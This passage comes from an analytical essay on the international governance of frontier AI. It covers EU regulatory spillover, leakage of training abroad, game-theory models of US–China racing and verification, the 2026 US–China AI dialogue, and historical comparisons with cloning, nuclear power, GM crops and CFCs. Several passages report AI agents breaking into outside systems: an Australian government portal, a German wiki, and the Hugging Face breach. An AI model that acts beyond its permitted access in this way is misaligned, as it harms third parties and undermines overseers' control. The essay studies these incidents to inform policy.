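The EU clearly meets the conditions on market size and strictness, but it is doubtful that it meets the one on enforcement while the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. The cost of making two versions depends on what the rule requires. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung asked at what stage a company would have to split its product. If a rule affects the training data or the training itself, the company needs a second model for Europe. If adding a filter or label at the end is enough, the company can easily do that only in Europe.

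Suppose that a second model costs $500 million to train, while following the European rule everywhere adds $50 million to the cost of a single model. The company will train one model and follow the rule worldwide. If the rule requires only a filter that costs $1 million to add for European users, other users will probably not get it. Applied to the AI Act's main duties on the most capable models, this gives:

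| Duty under the AI Act | Can a company confine it to Europe? | Likely effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model and reduce its risks | Hardly, if all markets use the same model | Large |
| Protect the weights from theft | No | Large |
| Publish a summary of the training data | No, since anyone can read it | Some |
| Report incidents to the AI Office | Yes | Small |
| Withdraw a model on the Commission's order | Yes | Small |

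Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected both effects for parts of the Act. They thought the de facto effect was most likely among large American companies with "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software. They wrote before the EU had agreed rules for general-purpose models, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties, so much of their forecast remains untested.

Developers of frontier models responded differently to the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed it by August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and the first published list of signatories included no leading Chinese developer. But signing did not necessarily change a company's practices. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, before the EU's duties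 applied. For these companies the EU's AI Act, like SB 53, mostly turned an existing practice into a legal duty.

Companies have also withheld or delayed products in Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The dispute was mainly about data protection law, not the AI Act. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU about two months later than in most other countries, after answering questions from the Irish privacy regulator. Withholding or delaying a release is much easier than retraining a model, so companies can realistically do that instead of changing the product everywhere.

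The de jure effect, in which other governments adopt EU-style rules, is weaker for frontier AI. Brazil's bill closely resembles the AI Act, and South Korea and Vietnam may have borrowed from it. But by early December 2026, no national government outside the EU had enacted a power like the EU's to take a general-purpose model off its market.

### How much development would move abroad?

Leakage is the movement of restricted activity to a jurisdiction that does not restrict it. In climate policy, economists measure it by dividing the increase in emissions abroad by the reduction at home. The same measure works for AI training. If a limit removes 100 units of training at home and 40 of them reappear abroad, leakage is 40% and training worldwide still falls by 60 units.

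But that training may be riskier abroad. If each unit there is twice as dangerous because oversight is weaker, the 40 units carry as much risk as 80 at home, and the limit achieves only a fifth of the intended reduction in risk. At 50% leakage, the limit would not reduce risk at all.

Training can leak in two ways. A company can move its own work to another country, or it can stay put while foreign rivals win its customers and hire its researchers. A few things limit both, though not equally:

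A developer that moves abroad needs tens of thousands of advanced chips there. The United States requires a licence to export them, so it could stop an American company from shipping them to a country where it did not want the company to train AI. The controls also slow the Chinese rivals who would gain most from American limits on AI. After the Commerce Department closed the loophole for rented chips in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, though Chinese companies were ordering few of them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

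A large training run needs a site with tens or hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Few countries have that much to spare, and connecting a new data centre can take years. Less development would therefore move abroad in the first years after a law than later.

Engineers can move more easily than data centres, but they need visas and may not want to leave. A government can also apply its rules to its own citizens and companies wherever they work, as the United States already does with some export controls.

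As in California, a company gains nothing by moving away if the law covers every model sold in the market it left. A duty to test models before release therefore pushes much less development abroad than a ban on training does.

China's draft export controls would make it harder for Chinese developers to leave, whatever the government intended. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers are seeking more customers abroad, and that Z.AI sells through American cloud services. They could still serve foreign customers online, but a company that wanted to move its core technology out of China to escape domestic limits would need the ministry's permission.

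If only a small state restricted advanced AI, almost all development would continue, because most of it already happens elsewhere. Much less would continue in the short term under a US restriction, since most of the computing power is in the United States. But that restriction would still give Chinese developers time to catch up, so whether either country restricts AI depends partly on what it expects the other to do.

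### A game between two host states

Suppose that two host states, A and B, each decide whether to restrict frontier development or to race. Neither knows what the other will choose. If both restrict, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they face more danger and neither gains a lead. A state that restricts alone gets 0. The payoff for racing alone is T, which people disagree about. The first number in each cell is A's payoff:

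| | B restricts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| A races | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will restrict. A can then expect:

- from restricting: 3p
- from racing: Tp + (1 − p)

If T is 4, racing is worth 1 + 3p, which is always one point more than restricting. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restricted. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance from B cannot solve it, because A would race even if certain that B would restrict.

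If T is 2, racing is worth 1 + p and restricting is worth 3p, so restricting is better when p is above 50%. At 60%, A expects 1.8 from restricting and 1.6 from racing. At 40%, it expects 1.2 and 1.4. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each state wants to restrict if the other does and to race if the other races, so both outcomes are stable. Two governments that would both prefer mutual restriction can still race because neither trusts the other to restrict.

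If T is below 3, a state should restrict when p, the probability that the other state restricts, is above 1 ÷ (4 − T). If T is 2.5, for example, that threshold is about 67%. If T is 3 or more, restricting is never the better choice.

The states may also disagree about T, the payoff from racing alone, and one state's high estimate can be enough to make both race. If A thinks T is 4 and B thinks it is 2, A will race whatever B does. If B understands this, it will race too, because it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

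Repetition makes cooperation easier. In a repeated version of the game, each round is followed by another with probability w, and if either state breaks a mutual restriction, both race from then on. With T at 4, a state that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, while a state that keeps the agreement gets 3 every round. Keeping it is at least as good if w is one third or more. But this works only if the loser of the first round can still compete in the next.

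### Which case fits the United States and China?

The argument for a low T is that losing control of an advanced AI would harm both countries, whichever one built it. The agent that entered an Australian government portal in June came from an American company, and a more capable system could do far more damage abroad. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that even Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, doubts people could control a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than them.

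An invented example shows how much depends on this risk. Suppose that racing alone is worth 4 if the winner keeps control of its AI and −6 if it does not. If q is the probability of losing control, then T = 4(1 − q) − 6q = 4 − 10q. Leaving the other payoffs unchanged:

- at a 5% risk, T is 3.5 and the state always races;
- at a 10% risk, T is 3, the dividing line;
- at a 20% risk, T is 2 and the state restricts if it trusts the other enough.

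Two officials who disagree only about whether the risk is 5% or 20% will therefore see two different strategic games. This is one reason evidence from model tests matters to diplomacy.

The reply is that a lead in AI would be decisive, because the country ahead could gain a military and economic advantage that its rival could never reverse, and the rival might be less careful with the technology. President Donald Trump took this view in November, telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI.) Bessent added that American developers had to stay at the frontier because their models are the best defence against attacks that use Chinese ones. If the winner does take everything, there is no later round in which to punish a country that cheats, so the hopeful result about repetition no longer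 applies.

A government's beliefs about the technology can drive its policy even if they are wrong. Trump claims the United States leads China by at least a year, perhaps two. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA). If both governments expect to win, at least one must be wrong, but both will still put a high value on racing.

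American policy on training limits in late 2026 fits a T of 4 better than a T of 2. China's position is harder to read. Xi Jinping has often called for human control of AI, but his government does not limit training either, and a country that is behind has more to gain from a limit that stops the leading country.

A country gains much less by racing alone on audits and incident reports, because a developer gains very little on its rivals by skipping an outside test that takes a few weeks. The two governments could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma over training and an assurance game over testing at the same time. Their agreements so far are consistent with this, since none of them would slow either country down.

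### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that such talks would give Washington valuable information about China's progress, risks and weaknesses. China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it.

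Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. Both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, which China's announcement did not use.

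Trump and Xi also described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). After the summit, Trump accused China of wanting to stop American progress and said he would not share technology, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

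#### What a hotline would need

A hotline is useful only if a government knows that something has happened. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and probably assign dedicated technical staff to the work. He thinks a likely reason to use the hotline is an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

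Neither country yet has a national reporting duty of this kind. Without one, Australia would not have received OpenAI's late report any sooner, even with a direct line between governments.

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) welcomes the US-China channel on AI but notes that it works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system.

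#### The Shenzhen meeting and what followed

On 10 November Bessent said that the next dialogue would cover shared methods for testing models and a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in major military actions.

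This agreement is known mainly from Bessent. VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. The same article says Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands, so the new understanding would widen that agreement. Neither government has explained what counts as a major action, how much human involvement is enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

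Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would reject any that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He has not said which regulations he would support.

The next session of the US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News. In early December it was still unclear whether the session had taken place. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Sky News Arabia). Tariffs and rare earths will leave them less time for AI, and their trade truce expires on 10 January.

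McGuire thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He still sees value in talks, because they help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. In the game, talks can raise p, and they can lower T if they persuade officials that the danger is real. They can't do much if one side still believes that winning is worth 4.

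### Laws that take effect only when others join

A country can avoid the risk of restricting AI alone by passing a law that takes effect only once named countries have passed equivalent ones. Several American states have made a conditional commitment of this kind in a compact on presidential elections, agreeing to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. The compact takes effect only when its members hold a majority of electoral votes, so no state has to go first.

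In the game, a state with a conditional law gets 1 instead of 0 if the other state doesn't join, because it keeps racing until the other does. If both states have such laws, neither can get the prize for racing alone by refusing to join, because the other's restriction would never start. Each state then gets 3 for joining and 1 for staying out, so joining is better even if T is 4, provided that both obey the law afterwards.

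A treaty that takes effect once its members hold a certain share of the world's AI computing power needs a carefully chosen threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 75% of this computing power and China about 15%, so the members could reach at most 85% without China and 25% without the United States. A threshold of 70% would let the treaty start without China, which Washington would not accept. A threshold above 85% would let either country block the treaty by staying out.

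A demanding trigger can also prevent an agreement from ever taking effect. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but still has not entered into force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states. Politicians might also pass a conditional law because they expect the condition never to be met. Negotiators can reduce this problem by giving countries a reason to join, as the ozone treaty did by restricting trade with countries outside it, or by starting with duties that are useful even if others do not join. For example, a country could require incident reports immediately and make only its limits on training conditional.

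Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten (2025) propose a treaty with a different condition. National AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. A government that doubts the danger could join more easily, because it would give up nothing until the auditors found a problem. But the members would have to trust the auditors' judgement, and the pause would still work only if every host state obeyed it.

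### How verification changes the 50% threshold

Under any of these agreements, a state could promise to restrict and then race in secret. Verification, meaning checks that let each state see whether the other complies, changes both sides of its calculation. Let d be the probability that the checks catch a cheat early enough for the other state to resume racing before it falls behind. Both then get 1. The payoffs become:

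- restricting while the other cheats: d, instead of 0
- cheating while the other restricts: T(1 − d) + d, instead of T

With T at 2, restricting is the better choice when p is above (1 − d) ÷ 2. With T at 4, it is better when p is above (1 − d) ÷ 2d. The confidence that a state needs in its rival is therefore:

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Confidence needed if T is 2 | Confidence needed if T is 4 |
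|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | Never enough |
| 25% | 37.5% | Never enough |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 12.5% |

Good checks can replace much of the trust between rivals. Once the chance of detection exceeds one third, they also turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A government that believes a lead is decisive could still accept an agreement if it expected to catch the other side cheating in time.

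A frontier training run can be over in two months, so a yearly inspection could come ten months too late. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes checking the chips themselves. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would compare this record with snapshots from a random sample of chips. They would also need to track chips from the factory, since the system would miss a secret data centre full of unregistered chips.

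Other methods, including satellite images, electricity records and protection for whistleblowers, are less precise but already exist. Combining them raises the chance of catching a cheat. If three methods each have a 40% chance and fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a state that hid its data centre from satellites would also choose staff who were unlikely to report it.

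False alarms would reduce the value of mutual restriction, from 3 to 2.8 if they make both states resume racing in 10% of cases. Inspectors could also learn commercial or military secrets, which may be the largest political obstacle. Uuk reports that three European advocacy groups have asked the EU to build its own capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results. That would be useful practice under easier conditions, because the EU can already demand records from companies that sell there. Neither the United States nor China has that right in the other's data centres, and Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up".

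## How closely have countries followed one another in restricting other technologies?

Governments have acted together to restrict some risky technologies but not others. Every member of the United Nations joined the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. Almost every government opposed cloning humans, but they never agreed on a treaty against it. After the Fukushima disaster, Germany closed its nuclear reactors, while China kept building them. The United States and the EU have disagreed about genetically modified crops for almost thirty years.

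### Human cloning: wide agreement without a treaty

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. In reproductive cloning, doctors would implant a human embryo made this way in a woman's womb. In research cloning, scientists would make the embryo the same way but take stem cells from it.

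Laws against reproductive cloning spread slowly, considering that hardly any government was in favour of it. Pattinson and Caulfield (2004), in *Variations and voids*, surveyed 30 countries and found that none explicitly permitted it, but seven had no national law. Of the 23 national laws, 18 dated from after Dolly, although some replaced older ones:

- 1997 to 2001: 7 laws
- 2002 to 2004: 11 laws

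Before the UN's debate on human cloning in October 2004, UNESCO counted 21 countries that explicitly banned it and eight that interpreted older laws as banning it, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban*. These 29 countries, most of them fairly rich, made up about 15% of UN members. By 2007, more than 50 countries had a ban, according to United Nations University (2007).

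France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted to ban research cloning too, because they feared that a narrower treaty would imply approval of it. Britain, which had a large biotechnology industry, said it would never join a treaty that banned research cloning. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter, with 15 abstentions (United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*).

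In March 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration on human cloning, adopted by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It called on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity, which left each state to decide which kinds of cloning that covered. Germany and France had started the process together, but Germany voted for the declaration and France voted against it. China, India, Britain and South Korea, which all wanted to keep research cloning legal, also voted against it.

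Diplomats who opposed a total ban pointed out to the Center for Public Integrity that many of the countries that wanted one had no cloning law at home. In the United States, the House passed a ban on all cloning in 2003, but the Senate did not. UNESCO considered a treaty again from 2008 to 2011 and gave up. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) reports that one adviser asked why Germany, which had thought a treaty timely in 2001, now thought one premature.

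The restriction on human cloning has lasted, and nobody has proved that a cloned human exists. A likely reason is that few people wanted to try. Cloning often failed in animals, the risks to mother and child were serious, and companies had almost no market to lose. Monitoring probably doesn't explain it, because an attempt would need only a small laboratory and could stay secret until someone announced a birth.

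### Nuclear power: one accident and many responses

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station. Within hours the German magazine *Der Spiegel* declared "the end of the nuclear age" (Uekoetter 2012). This was roughly true of Germany, where Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors only months earlier. It now shut the seven oldest and decided to close the rest by 2022. More than 80% of members of parliament voted for the plan, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Looking back*.

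In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, Italian voters rejected nuclear power in a referendum, as they had in 1987 after Chernobyl. China stopped approving new reactors for about a year and a half after Fukushima, then resumed approvals. It had 13 reactors operating at the time of the accident and more than 50 by 2025.

Dei, Locatelli and colleagues compared Germany, Italy, France and Britain in *Same events, different trajectories* and concluded that each country's response to a nuclear accident depended largely on conditions before it. Germany had an anti-nuclear movement dating from the 1970s, and a 2002 law had already banned new plants. In France the state owned most of the industry and made decisions centrally. Dei and colleagues also attribute the exits from nuclear power to direct democracy, which fits Italy's referendums but not Germany, where parliament made the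 decision.

*The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales and colleagues, 2018) examines 12 democracies over the two years after the accident. It suggests, as a hypothesis for further research, that a policy is most likely to change when intense protest agrees with public opinion and has the support of major political allies.

A shift in public opinion was not enough by itself to make countries restrict nuclear power. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* describes a survey of more than 23,000 people in 41 countries, in which support for nuclear power fell more in countries closer to Fukushima and in those with new reactors under construction. China was close to Japan and was building more reactors than any other country, yet it kept its nuclear programme, while Germany, about 9,000 kilometres away, decided to phase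 out nuclear power.

Giving up nuclear power was also harder for some countries than for others. It supplied more than a fifth of Germany's electricity in 2010 and about three quarters of France's, while Italy had no working reactors. Germany later agreed to pay its power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. No country could secretly run a large nuclear power station, but governments had not agreed to give up nuclear power, so China violated no agreement by building more.

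Some restrictions have not lasted. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. In September 2026 Italy's Senate voted 81 to 51 for a law that prepares a return to nuclear power but authorises no reactors yet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026). The government cited energy security, climate targets and rising demand for electricity. Italy had continued to import some nuclear electricity from its neighbours. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023 and has not reversed course, although Dei and colleagues cite polls from 2024 and 2025 in which most Germans wanted nuclear power back.

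### Genetically modified crops: a lasting split

American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996, and GM varieties now cover more than 90% of the country's maize, soybean and cotton fields. The EU stopped approving new GM crops in 1998 and resumed in 2004, with rules for labelling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain. European farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. When the EU let member states opt out of growing GM crops in 2015, 17 of the 28 did so for their whole territory.

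The industry's interests explain only part of this split. American seed companies and farmers had a lot to lose from a ban, but Europe had large companies in the business too, including Bayer and BASF. The political scientist Thomas Bernauer argued in *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (2003) that European campaigners divided the industry. Food companies and supermarkets stopped defending the technology because they feared losing customers, while American producers stayed mostly united. In an example of leakage, BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina in 2012.

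Countries outside the United States and the EU often adapted their policies on genetically modified (GM) crops to the markets they exported to. Argentina embraced GM soybeans, but for years it avoided approving crops that the EU had not accepted. In 2002 Zambia refused American food aid that contained GM maize, despite a famine, partly because it worried about its exports to Europe. Monsanto, an American company, also shelved a GM wheat in 2004 after wheat buyers in Europe and Japan objected. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's delays at the World Trade Organization and largely won in 2006, but European farmers still planted few GM crops.

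Laboratories can detect genetically modified (GM) material in grain shipments, so exporters have trouble hiding it. Seeds are harder to control because they reproduce. Farmers in southern Brazil planted smuggled GM soybeans for years before their government legalised the crop, temporarily in 2003 and permanently in 2005. Europe's restrictions on growing GM crops have lasted more than 25 years, but its farmers still feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soy.

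### Ozone-depleting chemicals: a restriction that every country joined

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 the first 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol. It required them to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments required them to stop almost completely. Developing countries got about ten extra years to comply and money from a special fund.

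DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed new limits in the early 1980s. It backed international limits in 1986 and announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It could afford to stop because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it expected to sell substitutes. But DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new American rules looked unlikely, and expanded it again when they looked likely. The prospect of regulation therefore helped create the substitutes that made a strict treaty possible.

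The United States also had good reason to act alone. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the law professor Cass Sunstein describes an official 1980s estimate that put the country's benefit from acting alone at about $1.4 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, and the cost at about $21 billion. In the game between two host states, this is like a very low payoff for racing alone.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave reluctant governments a reason to join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped selling to them as well. To avoid starting with too few members, the negotiators made the treaty take effect only after at least 11 countries, with two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it.

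Scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Another team traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions had fallen again by 2019.

### What frontier AI has in common with these cases

| Technology | Cost of a strict limit to industry | Substitute | Can others see a breach? | Spread of restrictions |
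|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Almost none | Other fertility treatments | Hardly | More than 50 national bans by 2007, no treaty |
| Nuclear power | High in some countries | Other sources of electricity | Yes | A few countries, some of which reversed |
| GM crops | High for American companies and farmers | Conventional crops | Often, but seeds spread | Lasting split |
| CFCs | Low for the leading producer | Available within years | Yes, with a delay | Every UN member |
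| Frontier AI training | Very high | No close one | Partly | No limit in force |

Supporters of an AI treaty cite the ozone treaty as a precedent, and the two cases are similar in some ways. A few companies dominate frontier AI, some of their executives have asked for rules, and chip controls could serve as the trade limits did. But DuPont gave up only a small part of its business, whereas advanced models are almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Smaller, specialised models could replace frontier models for some tasks, but nobody has found a substitute for all of them. The United States also joined the ozone treaty at the start, whereas a coalition that used chips as leverage would have to act against the United States. The ozone treaty is a more useful precedent for requiring audits and incident reports, which cost developers little.

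Governments agreed about reproductive cloning, the most extreme use of the technology, but disagreed about valuable related research. AI legislation could fail over a similar disagreement. The Sanders and Casar bill combines a ban on superintelligence with a pause on training other advanced models, so a legislator who supports only the ban has a reason to vote against the bill. Separating the extreme use from the valuable ones may be harder for AI than it was for cloning. A law can forbid doctors to implant a cloned embryo, but there is no equally clear step at which a useful model becomes a superintelligence.

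The response to Fukushima suggests that another serious AI incident would not make all governments act alike. It would probably have the most effect where voters were already worried and a party was ready to legislate, as in Australia after the Medicare breach. However, a country without reactors has no risk of accidents in its own nuclear power stations, while an AI agent can break into computers in a country that has no AI developers. AI development could also resume much faster after a restriction ended, because a developer with idle chips could start training again that day, whereas Italy needs years to build a reactor after changing its law.

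The regulation of GM crops most closely resembles the present pattern in AI, with the EU and the United States far apart and other countries watching the rules in their main export markets. Published model weights spread somewhat like smuggled seeds, since anyone who has a copy can make more. But an exporter of GM grain has to keep it separate from field to port, while an AI company can often change an online service for one region at little cost. European AI rules may therefore influence countries outside the EU less than European food rules did, except where the AI rules affect training itself.

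### Why famous cases can mislead

People remember the ozone treaty because it worked. Suppose governments considered restricting 50 dangerous technologies and succeeded with 5. If historians wrote about all 5 successes but only 5 of the 45 failures, half of their cases would be successes, although the true rate was 10%. Choosing four cases for their different outcomes avoids a list of only successes, but it doesn't show how common each outcome is.

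The four cases also differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. CFCs had a good substitute, a cooperative leading producer, effective trade rules and strong evidence of harm. Any one of these might have been enough, or the treaty might have needed all of them. A worldwide ban on CFCs would have seemed unlikely in the early 1980s, when DuPont was resisting new limits, but explanations written afterwards tend to make the result look inevitable.

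None of the four technologies was expected to bring a decisive military advantage, the main reason American officials give for racing China on AI. Biological weapons are a closer comparison in that respect, but a less encouraging one. The Soviet Union helped create the treaty that has banned them since 1975, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned its true size only after a leading scientist defected in 1989.

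## How closely would national decisions on advanced AI move together?

Governments acted together to restrict CFCs but remained divided over GM crops. The chance that several governments will restrict advanced AI together depends on each government's own chance of doing so and on how correlated their decisions are. The stronger the correlation, the more a forecaster who learns one government's decision should revise the estimate for another.

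### Three jurisdictions and a common shock

Take an invented example in which three jurisdictions each have a 30% chance of restricting frontier AI over the next few years. If the decisions are independent, so that one reveals nothing about the others, the chances are:

- all three restrict: 0.3³ = 2.7%
- at least one restricts: 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

Now suppose there is a 25% chance of a common shock, an event such as a serious AI accident that changes the incentives of many governments at once. If it happens, each jurisdiction has a 75% chance of restricting. If it doesn't, each has a 15% chance. Nothing else links them. Each jurisdiction's overall chance is still 30%, because 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.30, but the joint results change:

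- all three restrict: 0.25 × 0.75³ + 0.75 × 0.15³ ≈ 10.8%
- at least one restricts: 1 − (0.25 × 0.25³ + 0.75 × 0.85³) ≈ 54%

The average number of restrictions is the same in both cases, but when a shock is possible, they tend to occur together. If one jurisdiction restricts, the chance that any other given jurisdiction will too rises from 30% to about 53%, because the first decision is evidence that the shock has occurred.

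Forecasters who treat the three jurisdictions' decisions as independent will misjudge the chance of an AI slowdown. If a slowdown requires all three to act, multiplying three separate estimates gives only a quarter of the true probability. If one is enough, the same assumption makes a slowdown look more likely than it is.

Timing also matters for anyone planning a treaty. In the example, the chance that all three countries restrict is 42% after a shock and 0.3% without one. Negotiators would gain little by pressing for signatures in a year without a shock, but they could use that time to draft the text. If they start drafting only after a shock, public attention may fade before they finish.

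A shock can also push governments in opposite directions. An attack by AI agents might persuade country A to restrict them and convince its rival, B, that it needs them. Suppose the shock raises A's chance of restricting from 15% to 75%, as before, but lowers B's from 38% to 6%. B's overall chance is still 30%, but the chance that both restrict is only 5.4%, compared with 9% if their decisions were independent.

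### What pulls decisions together

Incidents reach many governments at once, partly because AI agents cross borders. Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site in May 2026, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. One disclosure can also lead to others. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found similar break-ins.

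Governments also hear from the same few companies and experts. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and dropped its opposition to four California bills, two of which Governor Gavin Newsom signed the next day. The blog post *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* complains that the companies whose engineering practices caused the Hugging Face breach largely wrote the response to it. It also points out that audits and federal assessments would not fix badly built test environments and are easier for large companies to afford than for small ones. Shared advice makes similar laws more likely, but if the advice is wrong, many governments will make the same mistake.

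Even without an incident, governments influence each other by copying laws, as when Illinois copied from California and New York. Using tested text saves legislators work and makes it harder for a company to argue that it can't comply.

Reciprocity is a willingness to restrict AI if others do. Protesters have asked the heads of AI companies to promise publicly that they would pause if all their competitors did. The blog post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* supports such promises, arguing that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10% because its staff and computing power would go to others. A government with similar doubts about acting alone could make the same promise, which would raise the chance of joint action without making the government more likely to act alone.

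### What pushes them apart

When one country restricts training, another can gain by hosting the companies that leave. The Gulf states, which have land and cheap energy, would have this incentive if the United States limited new data centres. An American limit would then make them less likely to restrict training themselves.

A government can also rely on other governments' laws. Suppose that requiring outside tests of a new model would bring Canada a benefit of 10 if nobody else requires them, but only 2 if the EU already does, because Canadians benefit from the European tests. If the burden of a Canadian law is 4, Canada will legislate only if the EU does not. Economists call this free-riding. It works best for tests of a model that a company sells everywhere, and less well for incident reports, because a company may send them only to the governments that require them.

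Rivalry makes some governments suspicious of any joint rules. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, President Donald Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Before the incidents, the R Street Institute (2023), an American think tank that favours light regulation, had already called bans and pauses futile because many nations would never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries were improving theirs.

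Because election calendars differ, the same incident reaches legislatures at different points in their election cycles. The summer's incidents came shortly before the US House broke for the midterms. Australia had no federal election due until 2028, and its government announced a plan within seven weeks of disclosing the Medicare breach. American legislators may catch up in 2027, but a later incident may have changed the debate by then.

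### What governments did between July and December 2026

The incidents of 2026 offer a test of the common-shock model. Inshe TV (2026), a Ukrainian outlet, claimed in November that the incidents had led to as many new AI laws, bills and lawsuits in two months as the world had previously produced in several years. Many of its examples concern deepfakes, voice cloning or chatbots for children, which fall outside the strictness scale. It also notes that China had been planning its AI rules before the incidents and that the EU had already postponed part of its law.

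The table separates the main steps on frontier AI by their cause.

| Date in 2026 | Jurisdiction | Step | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Illinois | Governor signs SB 315 | Earlier schedule; the legislature passed it in May |
| 2 August | EU | Commission gains powers over general-purpose models | Earlier schedule; legislators fixed the date in 2024 |
| 3 August | 15 US states | Attorneys general tell OpenAI to keep its records | Incidents |
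| 24 August | EU | Commission sends its first formal requests for information | Both; it had just gained the power |
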